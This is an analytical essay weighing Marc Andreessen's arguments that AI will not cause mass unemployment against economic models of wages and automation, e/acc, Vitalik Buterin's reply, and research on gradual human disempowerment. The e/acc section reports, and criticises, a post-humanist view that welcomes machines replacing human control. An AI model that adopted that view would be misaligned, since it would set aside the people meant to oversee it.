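# Marc Andreessen and the techno-optimist case against fears of AI unemployment and disempowerment

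## June 2023: the argument that AI cannot cause mass unemployment

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, the web browser that led to Netscape. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. He is also a leading spokesman for techno-optimism, the view that technology and free markets are the main source of human welfare and that societies should speed them up. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, he published a long essay on his firm's website, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

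Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI, so it gains if governments leave AI alone. He closes the essay by promising that the firm will back as many AI engineers as it can, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, from the same month, he described a16z as a "levered bet on the future". He makes the same kind of point about some of his opponents, whom he calls "Bootleggers" because they profit from the restrictions they ask for. But he adds that exposing motives isn't enough and that people have to judge the arguments on their merits, which seems the right rule for his own arguments too.

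Some people who worry about AI and work fear unemployment, where machines do the jobs and the wages stop. Others fear a loss of power, because people whose work nobody needs can no longer win anything by withholding it. Preventing poverty would not necessarily prevent this loss of power, since a population living comfortably on payments from the state might still have very little say in how things are run. Andreessen's essay lists five risks that people attribute to AI, including job loss and inequality but not loss of power through loss of work. On inequality, he answers that the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everybody.

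### From higher productivity to more jobs

Andreessen thinks the fear of mass unemployment rests on the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. Economists were criticizing this belief long before computers existed. Andreessen refers readers to Frédéric Bastiat, the French writer who satirized protectionism with a petition in which candlemakers ask the government to block out the sun because its light is free. According to Fortune (2026), a16z again centered its argument on the fallacy when it restated the case in 2026.

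Andreessen's own account starts with a single firm. The firm adopts a technology and gets more output from fewer inputs, and the price of its product falls. Customers spend the savings on other things. That extra demand makes it worthwhile to produce more, including products and whole industries that did not exist before, and the new producers hire the people whom machines replaced. Andreessen argues that wages rise too, because the market sets pay by marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker, or hour of work, adds. A worker with better tools produces more, so either the employer pays more or a rival will. He holds that human wants have no limit, so the cycle need never stop, and concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

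Andreessen addresses the objection that AI might replace all human labor, whereas earlier machines replaced only some kinds. If machines did replace all existing human labor, he writes, productivity would grow faster than ever before, the prices of existing goods would fall almost to zero, and spending power would soar. Entrepreneurs would rush to invent new products and would employ "as many people and AI as they could" to make them. If AI then took over that work too, the cycle would repeat at a higher level of wealth.

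The argument depends mostly on those last few steps. "People and AI" assumes that the entrepreneurs will want to hire people. The repetition also assumes that people do new work for a while before machines learn it. That describes the power loom and the spreadsheet well enough. But if an AI system can do the new work on the day somebody invents it, people have no time to earn a living from it.

### The March post: AI as an illegal technology

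Three months earlier, Andreessen had reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, a March 2023 post on his newsletter, he left the standard economics for later because he expected legal restrictions to stop AI first. He wrote that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy".

Andreessen bases this argument on a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in about a dozen sectors, not on a particular statute. Prices fall where firms are allowed to compete using new technology and rise in education, health care and housing, where he blames licensing, price fixing, cartels and regulators who serve the industries they regulate. He predicts that a wall-sized television will cost $100 and a four-year degree $1 million. Because the sectors with rising prices take a growing share of spending, he extrapolates to an economy that is 99 percent regulated and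 technologically stagnant. He says AI could not raise overall unemployment in such an economy, even if the Luddites were right this time.

The March and June arguments are consistent as alternatives. Either regulation keeps AI out and people keep their jobs, or AI gets in and the process described in June creates new ones. They also support each other in one respect, because if freed spending goes to hospitals and schools that are legally barred from replacing their staff with AI, people will do the new work. But Andreessen wants those barriers removed. As they are removed, the March argument applies to fewer jobs, and his case against mass unemployment depends more on the June argument.

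The March argument also has a gap, because a growing share of spending does not necessarily mean more open jobs. Occupational licensing, which Andreessen lists among the barriers to technology, also keeps out a laid-off programmer who wants to become a nurse.

### An industry of 100 workers

A simple example shows which parts of the June argument are arithmetic and which are assumptions. An industry has 100 workers, and wages are its only cost. A new technology doubles each worker's output, and competition halves the price. The number of workers the industry now needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If that elasticity is a constant e, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^e. Since each worker produces twice as much, the industry needs 100 × 2^(e−1) workers.

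With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow 2.83 times and the industry needs about 141 workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow 1.41 times and it needs about 71. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of exactly 1. Whether an invention enlarges or shrinks an industry's workforce therefore depends on the elasticity of demand, not on the technology itself.

In the shrinking case, 29 people have lost their jobs. Measured in units of one worker's wage, customers used to spend 100 on this product and now spend about 71, which leaves them 29 to spend on something else. If that something else consists entirely of human work at the old wage, it employs 29 people. Andreessen is right that anyone who counts only the 29 lost jobs has committed the fallacy.

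Now suppose that machines can also do two thirds of the new work. About 10 units of the freed spending then go to wages, and about 19 go to the machines' owners. Even if the owners spend all of it and total demand holds up, about 19 people are still looking for work at the old wage. The amount of work in the economy is not fixed in this example, but people get only part of the new work. They could get the rest by accepting less pay than the machines cost, which is why economists who study automation ask about wages at least as much as about jobs.

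### Three effects of automation on the demand for labor

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the framework that most economists now use for this problem. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a set of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for example, requires designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and finding customers. Either labor or capital does each task, and technology changes the division between them.

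Automation shifts some tasks from people to capital, which lowers the demand for labor (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, and the resulting growth raises the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Innovation also raises the demand for labor by creating new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Andreessen's argument that lower prices free up spending describes the productivity effect, and his argument that new industries will form describes the reinstatement effect. His essay treats displacement only as a problem that these two effects always solve.

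Acemoglu and Restrepo deny that automation always raises wages. In their accounting, the total wage bill equals the economy's output times the labor share, which is the part of income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. If output is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, the wage bill is 60. If automation raises output to 110 and cuts the labor share to 50 percent, the wage bill falls to 55. If it raises output to 130 with the same labor share of 50 percent, the wage bill rises to 65. The worst technologies for workers are therefore mediocre ones, which are just good enough to replace people but don't make anything much cheaper.

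Optimists can therefore reasonably reply that if AI is as powerful as its critics fear, its productivity effect should be enormous, and weak automation is the thing to worry about. Acemoglu and Restrepo also credit new tasks with keeping labor's share roughly stable through much of industrial history. But they get this reinstatement effect because their model defines new tasks as those in which labor has the advantage. They note in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, favor capital from the start. Their framework doesn't settle how many of AI's new tasks will favor capital, which is an empirical question.

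### Why output per worker can rise while wages fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh asked what happens to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They break jobs down into basic operations of the brain, which are much finer than the tasks in a job description. At that level, a new occupation is a new combination of operations people already perform. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job in 2023, for example, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, reading, judging the result and trying again, all of which people did before. If machines can perform the underlying operations, they can do the new job too, so its novelty doesn't protect workers.

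Their model also exposes a slip in Andreessen's account of wages. He says that pay follows marginal productivity, which is correct by the standard theory. But he then argues that workers in a firm full of technology are more productive, which sounds like a claim about average productivity, or total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal and average productivity can move in opposite directions. In a plant where ten people and many machines make 1,000 units a day, the average is 100 units per person. If an eleventh person would add only two units a day, because the machines already do nearly everything, another worker is worth only those two units to the employer.

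Korinek and Suh's equations give an exact version for an economy with equal amounts of labor and capital, a basic productivity of 1, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. At that elasticity, tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. If m is the share of tasks that machines can do, then up to m = 0.5, output per worker is Y = 1/(m² + (1−m)²) and the wage is (Y(1−m))².

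| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Output per worker rises throughout, but the wage rises only at first. It peaks when machines can do about 29 percent of tasks and is back at its starting level when output has doubled. Early automation helps workers because machines supply plenty of what human work needs alongside it. Later, people crowd into the few tasks that only they can do, and each additional worker there adds less. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten times as much capital and stronger complementarity, wages rise for much longer, until machines do about four fifths of tasks, and then fall much more steeply, by about 85 percent. While wages were still rising, people would have good reason to think that Andreessen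 was right.

Korinek and Suh also simulate economies where capital grows through saving and investment. If machines take over about one percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages keep pace, much as they did over the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages fall, then begin to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek writes that the outcome depends on how complex the various tasks are and how fast AI improves.

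Nobody in this model is unemployed, because everyone works at whatever wage clears the market. So Andreessen could be right that AI won't abolish jobs but wrong that it will raise wages. In practice, though, many people would stop working well before their pay fell to the cost of running a machine.

Optimists have several answers, and Korinek and Suh give the most precise versions. One is that the tail of hard tasks never ends. If the tail is thick enough, and machines move along it slowly enough for investment to keep up, wages rise forever. In *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly expected AI to take over only part of the economy, as software had. But this is a claim about what AI will be able to do, and the lump-of-labor fallacy has no bearing on it.

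Another answer is that customers will keep paying for human work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society chooses to keep human, such as a priest's or a judge's, and they show that enough of it can hold wages up even when machines could do everything. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, similarly argued that customers will still prefer human-made work and human company when AI can do every job, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Society loses nothing by keeping a job human if customers really do prefer a human, but it loses a great deal if a government has to hold the machines back. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of such a policy, wages grow exponentially, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. That is roughly the world Andreessen describes in his March post, where human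 labor survives in the regulated sectors, and he regards it as a disaster.

The reply closest to the spirit of the June essay accepts full automation and argues from its effect on research. After the collapse, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, but that amount can rise. If AI also automates science, general productivity can grow explosively and raise wages, even as labor's share of income shrinks. I find no error in this reasoning on its own terms, but it assumes that nothing else becomes scarce. Korinek and Suh show that once land, minerals or energy take even a tenth of income, wages in their mildest scenario peak after about ten years and later stagnate. They expect both effects to occur but have no model that combines them, so we can't tell from the theory which would be stronger.

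### The customers whom layoffs remove

This argument assumes that somebody buys the extra output. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) questions that assumption because laid-off workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff lowers the sales of every firm in its market.

In the paper's example, seven identical firms share a market. A worker costs $100 for a task and AI costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The worker makes up 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears only $5 of that loss, and its six rivals bear the other $30. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so each firm stops at 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms could bind themselves to a common policy, they would stop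 at 35 percent and all earn more. Knowing this doesn't help them, because a firm that held back alone would still lose sales from the others' layoffs and would miss out on the savings.

In this model, a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, would raise living standards but would not change each firm's calculation. A tax of $30 on each automated task would lead firms to automate the 35 percent of tasks that is best for them as a group.

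Andreessen's side can use the model itself to answer, because its result depends on how much of their income displaced workers recover. If they move into better-paid work, as his argument predicts, they recover more than 100 percent, and competitive firms automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive this case themselves and name data center and power supply construction as a possible source of such jobs. They think this unlikely because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings.

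The treatment of prices and owners is more open to attack. In the basic version, firms produce as many goods after the layoffs as before, and their revenue falls only because prices do. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI raise output as well, they concede that their measure understates what consumers gain from cheaper products. They also assume at first that owners spend nothing in the industry. When they relax this assumption, the problem shrinks, but it disappears only if owners spend enough of the savings there. With the numbers above, half would suffice. Money that owners spend in other industries still counts as lost, because the model contains only one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, since laid-off workers cut back everywhere. This is true of the workers, but the reply leaves out what owners spend in other industries.

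They write that the effect may currently be too small to detect if new jobs absorb people as fast as AI displaces them. They describe their finding as a weak point in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

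## October 2023: the Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism on abundance

Four months after the June essay, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), a much broader text written as a long series of short declarations, many of them beginning "We believe". It repeats the June account of jobs and wages in a few lines and says more about what people would gain from faster technological progress. Andreessen calls this abundance, a state in which technology has made most goods and services very cheap.

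### Falling prices as the measure of abundance

Andreessen writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices". He treats a fall in price as equivalent to a raise for everyone who buys the product, because they can afford more. He wants technology to push as many prices as possible to practically zero. He thinks that if intelligence and energy were "too cheap to meter", all physical goods could become as cheap as pencils, which are hard to manufacture but cost so little that nobody minds when a borrower keeps one.

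To get there, he wants advances in intelligence and energy to reinforce each other. He doesn't explain how, but presumably AI would help design better power plants and factories, and cheap power would run more AI. He would raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then increase it a thousandfold, using nuclear fission and later fusion. He thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion. In July, Fortune (2023) had reported on his ideal case, in which AI can do anything a person can and its benefits reach the whole population. The American economy might then grow by 100 percent a year instead of about 1.5 percent, though he expected lawyers to slow it down.

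Andreessen can use abundance to answer economists who expect wages to fall, because a smaller wage buys more if prices fall faster. If pay halves while prices drop by 90 percent, a worker can buy five times as much as before. If pay drops by 99 percent with the same price drop, the worker can buy a tenth as much. Korinek and Suh already account for falling prices by measuring wages in goods, so a wage collapse in their model means that workers can buy less.

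Some prices may also not fall. The pencil comparison covers physical goods, but the price of a home in a big city is largely the price of land. If everything except rent became free, a tenant who spends half their income on rent would save only the other half, and might then have to spend some of those savings outbidding other tenants.

### The techno-capital machine and human mastery

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine". He takes the term from Nick Land, a British philosopher who described capitalism and technology as a single process escaping human control. Andreessen keeps the idea of a process that spirals upward forever, but he insists that it "works for us". He writes that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

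He gives no argument for the "always" and then condemns victim mentality. Elsewhere he grants that it is "undoubtedly true" that technology takes choices away from people as machines make decisions for them, but he answers that abundance gives people more freedom than they lose. This answer is fair for private life, where a washing machine frees an afternoon, but weaker for public decisions.

Andreessen also rejects UBI, which he thinks would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He believes people need to be useful, productive and proud. He accepts public support in general and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. But without UBI, his program depends heavily on there being enough well-paid jobs. If there weren't, people without property would have to live on that welfare system, and his remark about zoo animals would apply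 to them too. The remark is surprisingly close to the fear of losing power, since zoo animals are well fed but have no say in how they live.

### Who receives the gains

In the June essay on a16z's website, Andreessen uses Tesla to support his claim that owners profit most by selling to everyone. In 2006 Elon Musk published a plan to build an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, and use that money to build a cheaper one. Musk became the richest man in the world, and Andreessen points out that he would have earned less by selling only to the rich. Andreessen expects competition to lower AI companies' prices in the same way, so that customers "capture most of the generated value".

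This is a good argument about access to AI, but it is much less relevant to income. Most people sell their work as well as buy things, and their employers can buy cheap AI as easily as they can. An accountant might save $500 a year on software and lose a $50,000 salary to the same software. Musk's fortune is also an awkward example, because it shows that a company can sell to millions of people while its owner becomes extraordinarily rich.

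In the Manifesto, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, while the other 98 percent goes to society. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), Nordhaus studied American business outside farming for the years 1948 to 2001 and put innovators' overall share of the gains at 2.2 percent. He estimated that they kept about 7 percent in the first year, and that their share then fell by about 20 percent a year as patents expired, rivals copied them and better products appeared. At that rate, they keep about 2.3 percent after five years and less than 1 percent after ten, while customers go on benefiting.

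The estimate is decent evidence against assuming that AI companies will keep most of the value AI creates. Nordhaus used it to explain the dot-com bubble. If technology entrepreneurs could have kept 90 percent of the gains, that would have justified a rise of about $6 trillion in their firms' value, close to what investors added between 1995 and 2000. His own estimates justified a rise of about $400 billion. AI companies could be just as easy to imitate. In the June essay, Andreessen described AI as "math and code" that anyone can learn to build from free courses and open-source software.

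But 2.2 percent is an average over very different industries. Nobody can own better weather forecasting, so its benefits go to the public, whereas a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of the gains. How much AI companies keep will depend on how easily rivals can match their best systems, and we can't learn that from data that end in 2001.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent figure also leaves out most of what owners earn, because it counts only profits above the normal return for investing money and taking risks. Nordhaus put these extra profits at about 0.19 percent a year of the value of capital, while non-financial corporations were earning 5.9 percent after tax, so nearly all of their profit was not a reward for innovation. If data centers and robots come to do most of the work, their owners could receive most of the economy's income as ordinary returns, even if innovators made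 no extra profit. John Cassidy raised this possibility in The New Yorker, asking what happens if the benefits of AI abundance stay largely with the companies and investors that own the technology. The figure also doesn't show how the rest of the gains were divided among individuals, so it can't show whether a person who lost a job to a machine ended up better off.

### Comparative advantage and the price of AI

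The Manifesto claims that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's principle that each party gains by doing the work that requires it to give up the least, even if another party is better at everything.

Suppose one running copy of an AI system can write ten reports or four lesson plans in an hour, while a person can write one of either. The person should write lesson plans and leave the reports to the AI. Each plan the person writes saves the AI enough time to write two and a half more reports, while the person gives up only one.

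The person's pay depends on the price of the AI, because nobody will pay a person more for a lesson plan than the AI would charge.

| Price of an AI instance per hour | AI's cost per report | AI's cost per lesson plan | Person's pay per hour | Hours of work to pay $1,000 in rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $50 | $50 | 20 |
| $2, in unlimited supply | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 2,000 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in both rows. Andreessen could point out that reports and lesson plans have also become a hundred times cheaper, so an hour's pay still buys two and a half reports. If AI alone could make everything people need, they would be no worse off. But even someone who worked all 730 or so hours in a month at 50 cents an hour would earn only about $365, which won't pay a landlord who still charges $1,000.

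Comparative advantage shows who should do which work, but *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or the distribution of the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise warns that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. The usual textbook version of Ricardo's theory can't guarantee high employment because it assumes that everybody has work. It also takes each country's workforce as given. When England traded with Portugal, it couldn't create another million Portuguese workers whenever wages there rose, but AI companies can run more copies of a system as long as they have the computers and power.

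### Noah Smith's defense: computing power as the limit

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, made a more careful case that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better at everything. He imagines a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary but still employs him, because Marc's time is limited and worth more spent on deals. Smith thinks limited computing power could constrain AI in the same way.

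In one of Smith's examples, a unit of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor provides an appointment worth only $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200, which is more than the AI could produce alone in either job. Smith adds that a society made very rich by AI might happily pay $2,000 for a human doctor's appointment.

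Readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and so keeps up the value of its best uses. That reply covers only demand. Suppose companies build so many computers that the best remaining use for another unit of computing power is worth $100. An AI appointment then costs $100 and provides $1,000 worth of care. The human doctor, who provides a fifth as much care, can charge at most $20, and less if patients prefer one excellent appointment to five mediocre ones.

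In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman asked Smith why an economy aimed only at output wouldn't put everything into making more chips. Farmland could hold solar panels, he argued, and a farm robot could clear ground for a chip factory. Smith had pointed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, as a sign that energy isn't the only bottleneck. Newman replied that companies could still build more factories, previous-generation ones if necessary, and Smith agreed.

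They eventually agreed on most of the conditions. People will have plenty of work if something naturally limits the supply of AI, or if governments limit it, for example by capping the electricity that data centers use. Otherwise the public could share in the wealth through something like Alaska's fund, which pays residents from oil revenue. If none of this happened and AI could replace every human skill, a large part of the population could become very poor. Newman doubted that any serious natural limit would appear. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that if AI does the same work with fewer resources than it takes to keep a person alive, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because those resources would produce more if used for AI.

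Smith had considered this danger in the original article. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but cars made better use of the city land and human care that horses needed. He expected governments to stop AI from similarly pricing people out of energy. When he reposted the article in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and he favored some legal limit on the land and energy that data centers can take. By his account, then, the outcome depends partly on whether governments will still protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. The writers who fear disempowerment doubt that they will.

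This defense is also awkward for Andreessen, because Smith's argument depends on computing power staying scarce, while the Manifesto's goal is intelligence that is too cheap to meter (the second row of the table). Andreessen can have both abundance and decent living standards if energy, housing and food become cheap as fast as AI does. If AI becomes cheap ten years before housing does, people have to live for those ten years on very low pay or on the public support he dislikes.

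### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

The Manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Land and two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) had set out the ideas behind effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI and technology developed as fast as possible. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist who founded the hardware startup Extropic.

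Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter in a flow of energy can arrange itself to capture and use up more of that energy. They conclude that the universe favors futures in which matter gets better at this. Living things do it by reproducing, and intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Verdon and bayeslord see companies and states as larger organisms that do the same. In the notes, they describe capitalism as "a form of intelligence" because it moves resources toward whichever of these organisms uses them best.

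They therefore want markets to decide how society uses a new technology. In support, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They argue that regulation reduces variety and that regulators work with models far too simple for an economy. The difficulty planned economies have had in setting prices gives this argument some support.

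They don't aim to keep humans in control of the process. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists" and expects consciousness to move into machines so that it can spread to the stars. The notes compare a human-centered view of intelligence to the old belief that the sun goes around the earth. They contain nothing about wages or prices, and measure success by how much energy civilization captures and uses.

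The physics doesn't support this conclusion. Even if thermodynamics favored a certain future, that wouldn't make the future desirable or determine how fast anyone should move toward it. Fisher's theorem is even less comforting, because average fitness rises when the less fit leave fewer descendants. In an economy where people compete with AI, average fitness could rise quickly while people did badly.

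Andreessen shares effective accelerationism's trust in competition and dislike of regulation, but his aim is to benefit people, whom he calls "the ultimate resource". If machines ended up running a civilization that kept growing, his promise of human mastery would have failed, while Verdon and bayeslord could call the outcome a success. The manifesto lists both of them among its patron saints without mentioning this difference.

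### Buterin's reply: choosing the direction

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, answered the Manifesto in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he thinks some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people have to choose them deliberately because the profit motive alone won't lead there. He notes that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate had attracted engineers and public money. He denies that a "techno-capital machine" solved these problems.

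Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, with the "d" standing mainly for defense, but also for decentralization and democracy. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, secure software and infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. He admits that many technologies are hard to classify. Andreessen would add that no central authority knows enough to choose well, an argument the Manifesto takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Buterin shares some of that distrust and wants to avoid plans that give a small group great power. But somebody still has to organize the choice of technologies, and his environmental examples relied on governments to do it.

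Buterin's other disagreement with Andreessen is about human control of AI. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, people enjoy complete material abundance while superintelligent machines make all the important decisions, and Buterin thinks these people are little more than pets. He also doubts that people could stay in charge of machines far smarter than they are, because a society that let the machines decide would outcompete one that insisted on human control. This is a serious problem for the Manifesto, since Andreessen relies on competition to produce abundance and never explains why it would leave people in charge.

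By 2026, e/acc was mostly dead as a movement, according to *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026). Its argument with Buterin continued, and Andreessen's own firm hosted it in March 2026 on the a16z crypto show, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or technical restrictions can concentrate it, and Buterin replied that a single company or state in control of the best AI would be as dangerous as a nuclear monopoly. Competition might well prevent such a monopoly, but power can be spread among many AI companies without reaching people whose work none of them needs.

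## 2025: the reply of the authors who fear disempowerment

In the year of Andreessen's two essays, two researchers in MIT's physics department described a risk missing from his list, the loss of power. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) wrote that people whom the economy no longer needed would eventually lose their bargaining power, which is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need. They expected this loss to extend to politics and social life. But most of the paper is about why the people whom AI threatens don't resist it together.

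### Why threatened workers don't unite

They answer that AI reaches different occupations at different times. When image generators improved in 2022, some illustrators panicked, but others heard that the technology was overhyped and decided to wait. A year later, the generated pictures were good enough to compete with theirs. Activists who wanted to help illustrators sue had trouble finding lawyers, perhaps because lawyers didn't yet feel threatened. By the time AI can replace lawyers, illustrators may have no income left to help them.

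Park and Tegmark model this as a series of battles between a movement that wants to restrict AI to assisting workers and one that wants no such restrictions. Each movement splits its strength equally among its camps, and the stronger camp is more likely to win a battle. If the workers' side has m camps, and the other side has n camps and s times the total strength, the workers' side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n). It wins the conflict by getting n battles ahead and loses by falling m behind. If the other side is four times as strong but has ten camps, a united workers' side wins the conflict 60 percent of the time. With two camps it wins 39 percent of the time, and with five camps about 0.1 percent.

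Suppose a lawyer could help unite the two camps at some cost to herself, and that winning would be worth $10,000 a year to her. If she discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the better odds are worth about $43,000. If she discounts it at 50 percent, they are worth about $4,300, and she may well stay out. She will also stay out if she thinks that either side is certain to win, that her own job is safe, or that AI will make her better off. Andreessen would say that it will, and the model can't show that he is wrong, because her gain or loss is one of its inputs.

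The paper's best example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 146 days and won protections against AI. During the strike, the actor Justine Bateman warned that this was the last time the unions would have leverage. The studios gave in because they still needed writers, so the strike is probably better evidence for the bargaining-power argument than for the model of divided camps.

### What firms and states need from people

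Two longer texts developed that argument in 2025. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. They think these systems serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems couldn't function without people. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit treats the second reason as the more important one.

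Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that technology companies have done their engineers' laundry and served them free meals because a rival might otherwise hire them away. They also note that states build schools and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Kulveit and colleagues add that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and a population that mostly obeys without force. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy and labor receives about 60 percent of income, so businesses depend on people as customers as well as workers.

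AI could remove these needs gradually. Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to stop hiring junior staff, then lay people off from the bottom up, until some companies have no human employees. In their example, an AI system that outperforms a junior analyst costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the analyst. As wages shrink, governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and would automate their offices, police and armies, partly because they fear falling behind other countries. All of this could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, because the owners would have less reason to ask for things that benefit everyone else.

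Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while household spending doubles from 70 to 140. People can buy twice as much, but their spending directs only 14 percent of the economy, down from 70. Higher wages would not necessarily prevent this loss of influence. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labor's share of income will probably approach zero eventually, but leaves open whether wages will rise.

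### How losses in one area cause losses in another

People who lose ground in the economy would normally turn to the government for help. But AI companies would have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change too. Ideas that ruined the communities that adopted them have tended to die out with those communities. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, harmful ones can survive without healthy human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, calls this point about culture a great one. Voters who get most of their news and advice from AI may then find it harder to agree on what to demand from the government.

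The most important of these links concerns redistribution. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves poverty, but citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's safety then rests on the state alone.

I find this a convincing account of what could go wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. Influence can also run the other way, as when angry voters force a government to regulate an industry, and the paper doesn't estimate which effect would be stronger. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving while it still needed human operators, firms and states would go on needing people.

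### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine take their title from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil needs its people's taxes less, so it has less reason to educate them or bargain with them. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

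But oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were autocracies that earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, whereas in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

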